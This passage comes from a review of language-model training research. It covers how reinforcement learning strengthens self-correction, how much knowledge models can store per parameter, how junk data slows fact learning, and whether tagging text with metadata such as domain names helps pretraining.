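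The fine-tuning examples came from the game itself, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried general text. They selected web pages on mathematics that showed checking and backtracking, had a model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, Llama again did about as well as Qwen. A control set of the same size and format, made from pages without those behaviours, brought little improvement.

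This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens self-correction learned in earlier training, and sometimes builds new ability on top of it. Consistent with this, *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning did not bring out self-correction in Korean in models that initially reasoned poorly in the language.

So Allen-Zhu is largely right that the data should contain corrected mistakes. His claims about when they must appear and how much training they require are less well supported. Gandhi's 8.3 million tokens are a tiny fraction of the 39 billion that Ye and colleagues used, although they helped only when combined with reinforcement learning, and the test was a single game. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers now also use mid-training, typically on 100 to 500 billion tokens,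 to instil checking and backtracking so that reinforcement learning can amplify them later.

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) make the best case for starting earlier. They pretrained models of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Worked reasoning made up a fifth of the data for some models and none for the others. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the best model with early reasoning data averaged 56.7 on eight benchmarks, against 37.9 for the model without it. Before reinforcement learning, doubling the fine-tuning data for the model without early reasoning raised its score from 26.6 to 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model pretrained on reasoning data.

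The gap is large, but the models given reasoning data early received it in both stages, so they had more of it in total. Akter and colleagues also varied worked reasoning of all kinds and did not test corrected mistakes separately. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning has good reason to include some corrected mistakes beforehand, but there is little evidence yet that they have to come before mid-training.

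## Marking useful text when most of the data is junk

In Part 3.3, Allen-Zhu and Li measure how many facts a model can store, and how many fewer it stores when most of its training text is junk. They count training in exposures, where each appearance of a fact, in any wording, is one exposure. One pass over a web corpus may include a million exposures to the fact that Washington is the US capital, but only one to a little-known chemist's birthplace. They report the result as a capacity ratio, the bits of knowledge a model has stored divided by its number of parameters. A model with 100 million parameters that has stored 220 million bits has a ratio of 2.2.

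### Counting knowledge in bits

The training text again consists of biographies of invented people, so the information in it can be measured in bits. A person's attributes have about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so specifying one takes 47.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of that number). Picking 100,000 names out of 160 million possible names adds about 10.6 bits per person. A set of 100,000 people therefore holds about 5.8 million bits. A model gets full credit for giving the right values with certainty, less credit the lower the probability it assigns to them, and none for reproducing the wording.

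Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on data about up to 10 million people. The best capacity ratios were about 2 after 1,000 exposures of each fact and about 1 after 100 exposures, and no model exceeded 2.3. The models could also use what they had stored, answering nearly as many questions as their memorisation allowed in a test like that of Part 3.1. From these figures, Allen-Zhu and Li predict that a model of 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which they estimate at under 14 billion bits.

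The figure of 2 bits per parameter depends on what one counts. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter for models trained on random tokens, which have no grammar or phrasing that the model must also learn.

Rewriting greatly improved question answering in Part 3.1, and it uses little extra capacity. The ratio was slightly higher when templates reworded the biography for each exposure than when the model trained on one fixed biography per person 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li think the model wastes capacity memorising the sentences when they are fixed. When Llama 2 wrote 40 biographies of each person, the ratio fell somewhat, most of all in small models, because Llama added irrelevant details that varied between versions. But the 40 versions required far less than a 40-fold increase in model size.

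### Seven eighths junk

For the junk experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li took one eighth of the training tokens from biographies of the people they wanted the model to learn about, and seven eighths from biographies of 100 million other people. With 200,000 useful people at 100 exposures, each junk person appears only once or twice in the whole run, too rarely for the model to learn much about any of them. (Allen-Zhu and Li give the figure as 0.2 times, which seems to leave out that there is seven times as much junk as useful text.)

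The table compares each model's capacity for useful facts with that of a model trained without junk for 100 exposures. The last column illustrates each factor by applying it to a hypothetical model with 100 million parameters that would store 1 bit per parameter without junk.

| Junk | Special token before useful text | Exposures of each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
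| None | No | 100 | Baseline | 100M bits |
| 100 million people | No | 100 | Up to 20 times lower | 5M bits |
| 100 million people | No | 300 | 3 times lower | 33M bits |
| 100 million people | No | 600 | 1.5 times lower | 67M bits |
| 100 million people | No | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower | 77M bits |
| 1,000 people, endlessly repeated | No | 100 | Unchanged | 100M bits |
| 100 million people | Yes | 100 | 2 times lower | 50M bits |
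| 100 million people | Yes | 300 | Unchanged | 100M bits |

The run with 1,000 exposures took 80 times as many training tokens as the baseline and still ended with a lower ratio. Without junk, 1,000 exposures would have brought the ratio to about 2, so the real loss is closer to 2.6-fold. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain this, because Allen-Zhu and Li searched harder for good settings in the runs where they expected junk to do damage.

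The junk seems mainly to slow learning, since longer training recovers most of the loss. This is probably because the model has no way to distinguish new biographies of people who will appear again from those of people who won't. Each junk biography therefore pushes the weights towards facts that will never help with a later prediction. Repeated junk doesn't cause this harm, because the model soon learns the facts about those 1,000 people and has little left to learn from them.

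A single special token at the start of each useful text removes the uncertainty about which text is worth storing. Only the facts that follow the token recur, so storing them lowers the training loss, and the model learns this without being told what the token marks.

Allen-Zhu and Li's conference slides call using domain names "a simple fix", but this advice is an extrapolation from the result. In the experiment, one token perfectly separated two kinds of text. Real domain names number in the millions, most label few pages, and many sites publish both knowledge and junk. Allen-Zhu and Li also studied only pretraining in this experiment and did not test whether fine-tuning could add the facts that a model had failed to store.

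### Domain names on real web text

Gao, Wettig and colleagues at Princeton ran the most direct test in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They put the domain name before each web page for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training, which needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Models of 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also improved.

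The final stretch of training without tags was essential. When every page carried its domain name to the end of training, the average score on untagged test questions dropped to 50.3, well below ordinary training. Strictly following the advice to tag everything would therefore have hurt performance.

In one variant, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, and the model did just as well. This supports the claim that a model needs no prior idea of which sources are good. However, short topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", worked about equally well (56.6). The tags may therefore help by grouping similar documents, rather than by steering the model towards sources rich in knowledge. Gao and colleagues leave both explanations open. The score on the knowledge test MMLU rose by only 0.2 points, which is hard to reconcile with a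 large gain in stored facts.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, got a more mixed result with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They tagged text with its full web address and left 10% untagged throughout training. When each test question followed five worked examples, the tagged model averaged 47.8 on nine benchmarks, against 46.7 without tags, and it matched the untagged model's final score after 60 billion tokens. Without the worked examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. Tags for topic, format or a coarse quality score didn't help, and adding the quality score to the web address removed the gain. Gao's recipe also brought no improvement in this study, though the corpus and test procedure were different.

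Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a likely reason why the length of the prompt matters. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, they trained models on strings from artificial grammars like those of Part 1. Each string came from one of 32 grammars, and up to five tags in front of it narrowed down which one. They hid the tags on half of the training strings and in every test. Given the first 5 symbols of a string, a model trained without tags completed it grammatically 81% of the time, compared with 7% for a model trained with three tags and 0% for one trained with five. Given 25 symbols, the same three models scored 82%, 88% and 83%.

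A model that can read the source off a tag gets less practice inferring it from the text. When a prompt is long, the model can still infer the source and use what it learned from the tags, but a short prompt contains too little text for this. This is a drawback for the use Allen-Zhu and Li have in mind, since a question about a fact is usually short and comes without a domain name.

Later work from Fan's group makes the benefit of domain names look even smaller. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) kept the same setup and found average scores of 47.7 with full addresses, 47.2 with domain names alone, and 46.7 with ordinary training. Quality scores with ten times finer steps raised the average to 47.3, so quality labels can help if they are detailed enough. But adding the same five meaningless tokens to every text also raised it, to 47.1. The model had apparently learned to use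 these tokens to record each document's quality, which it could infer without a label.

These differences of half a point to one point are smaller than the random variation that Allen-Zhu describes for single benchmarks at this scale. Averaging over nine or ten benchmarks reduces that variation, and Fan and colleagues averaged their better settings over three runs, so the gain from full addresses is probably real. The gain from domain names alone is less certain. No test showed anything like the tenfold improvement from the special token in Part 3.3.

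Tags may still be justified by their other uses. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of news labelled with web address, country and continent. They asked questions whose answers differ between countries, such as which agency publishes the census, and gave the country as a tag. Training with tags increased how often the model's preference shifted correctly between two countries, from 6.0% to 7.8% at 1 billion parameters and from 21.4% to 24.1% at 3 billion. At least one developer has used tags in a large released model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes pretraining with the content type, language, domain and source in front of each text. This shows that the method is practical at scale, but not how much it contributed to the model's performance.

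### Junk that does not look like knowledge

The junk in Part 3.3 has exactly the same form as the useful text, whereas most web junk, such as advertisements and lists of serial numbers, rarely reads like an encyclopedia article. This makes the experiment's junk about as hard to recognise as possible, which inflates both the damage it does and the value of a tag. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu left infrequent junk out of his test of knowledge capacity because, he says, its effects can depend heavily on how the rare samples are formatted.

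*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tests the effect of easily recognised junk. Some runs added web pages with their words in random order, up to eight times as much as the ordinary text, and others added strings of random characters. The junk hurt a model of 15 million parameters, but sufficiently large models, trained for long enough, matched those trained without junk and even gained something from the shuffled pages. The experiments measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, not how many facts they could recall, so the result does not contradict Part 3.3. It does suggest that large models can ignore obvious junk without a tag.

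Ordinary web text causes a different problem from junk, because a model can learn a great deal from it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of people with FineWeb-Edu. A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. With a 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million people, accuracy rose from near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text to 80% when they made up 40%.

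Longer training hardly helped. Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on 512 billion tokens at a share of 20%, so each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy stayed near zero. In Part 3.3, by contrast, 1,000 exposures made up for most of the damage at a share of only 12.5%.

Web text probably makes the difference by competing for the model's capacity. Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes whatever is worth most for its weight. A small model lowers its loss more by using its capacity to predict web text than by storing a birthplace that rarely comes up. As the model grows, extra capacity improves its predictions of web text less and less, until storing the biographies lowers the loss more. The biographies all appear about equally often, so they become worth storing at about the same model size, which explains the sudden jump.

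The theory also predicts how frequent a fact must be for a model to learn it. This minimum frequency should fall in proportion to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's size and α describes how fast the loss on web text falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, which gives an exponent of 1.283, and measured an exponent of 1.152. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times rarer. A large model may therefore learn from a share of useful text that is too low for a small one, so data-mixture experiments on small models can mislead.

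Gu and colleagues did not try a tag, but it would probably do little against this kind of competition. The model can already distinguish a biography from a web page by its first few words, but storing the biography lowers the training loss less than using the same capacity for web text. Their remedies instead raise the frequency of each fact. In one experiment, they removed half of the biographies while keeping the total share of biographical text the same, and accuracy rose from near zero to 37%.

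The other remedy is a form of rewriting. Gu and colleagues continued pretraining a 410-million-parameter model on a mix of 90% general text and 10% real Wikipedia biographies. They condensed each person's name, birth date and occupation into one short line and added these lines to the biographies, keeping the combined share at 10%. Once the lines amounted to 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned about 20 times as many facts. Rewriting helped here largely because the short lines fit more exposures of each fact into the same number of tokens, whereas in Part 3.1 it helped by adding variety.
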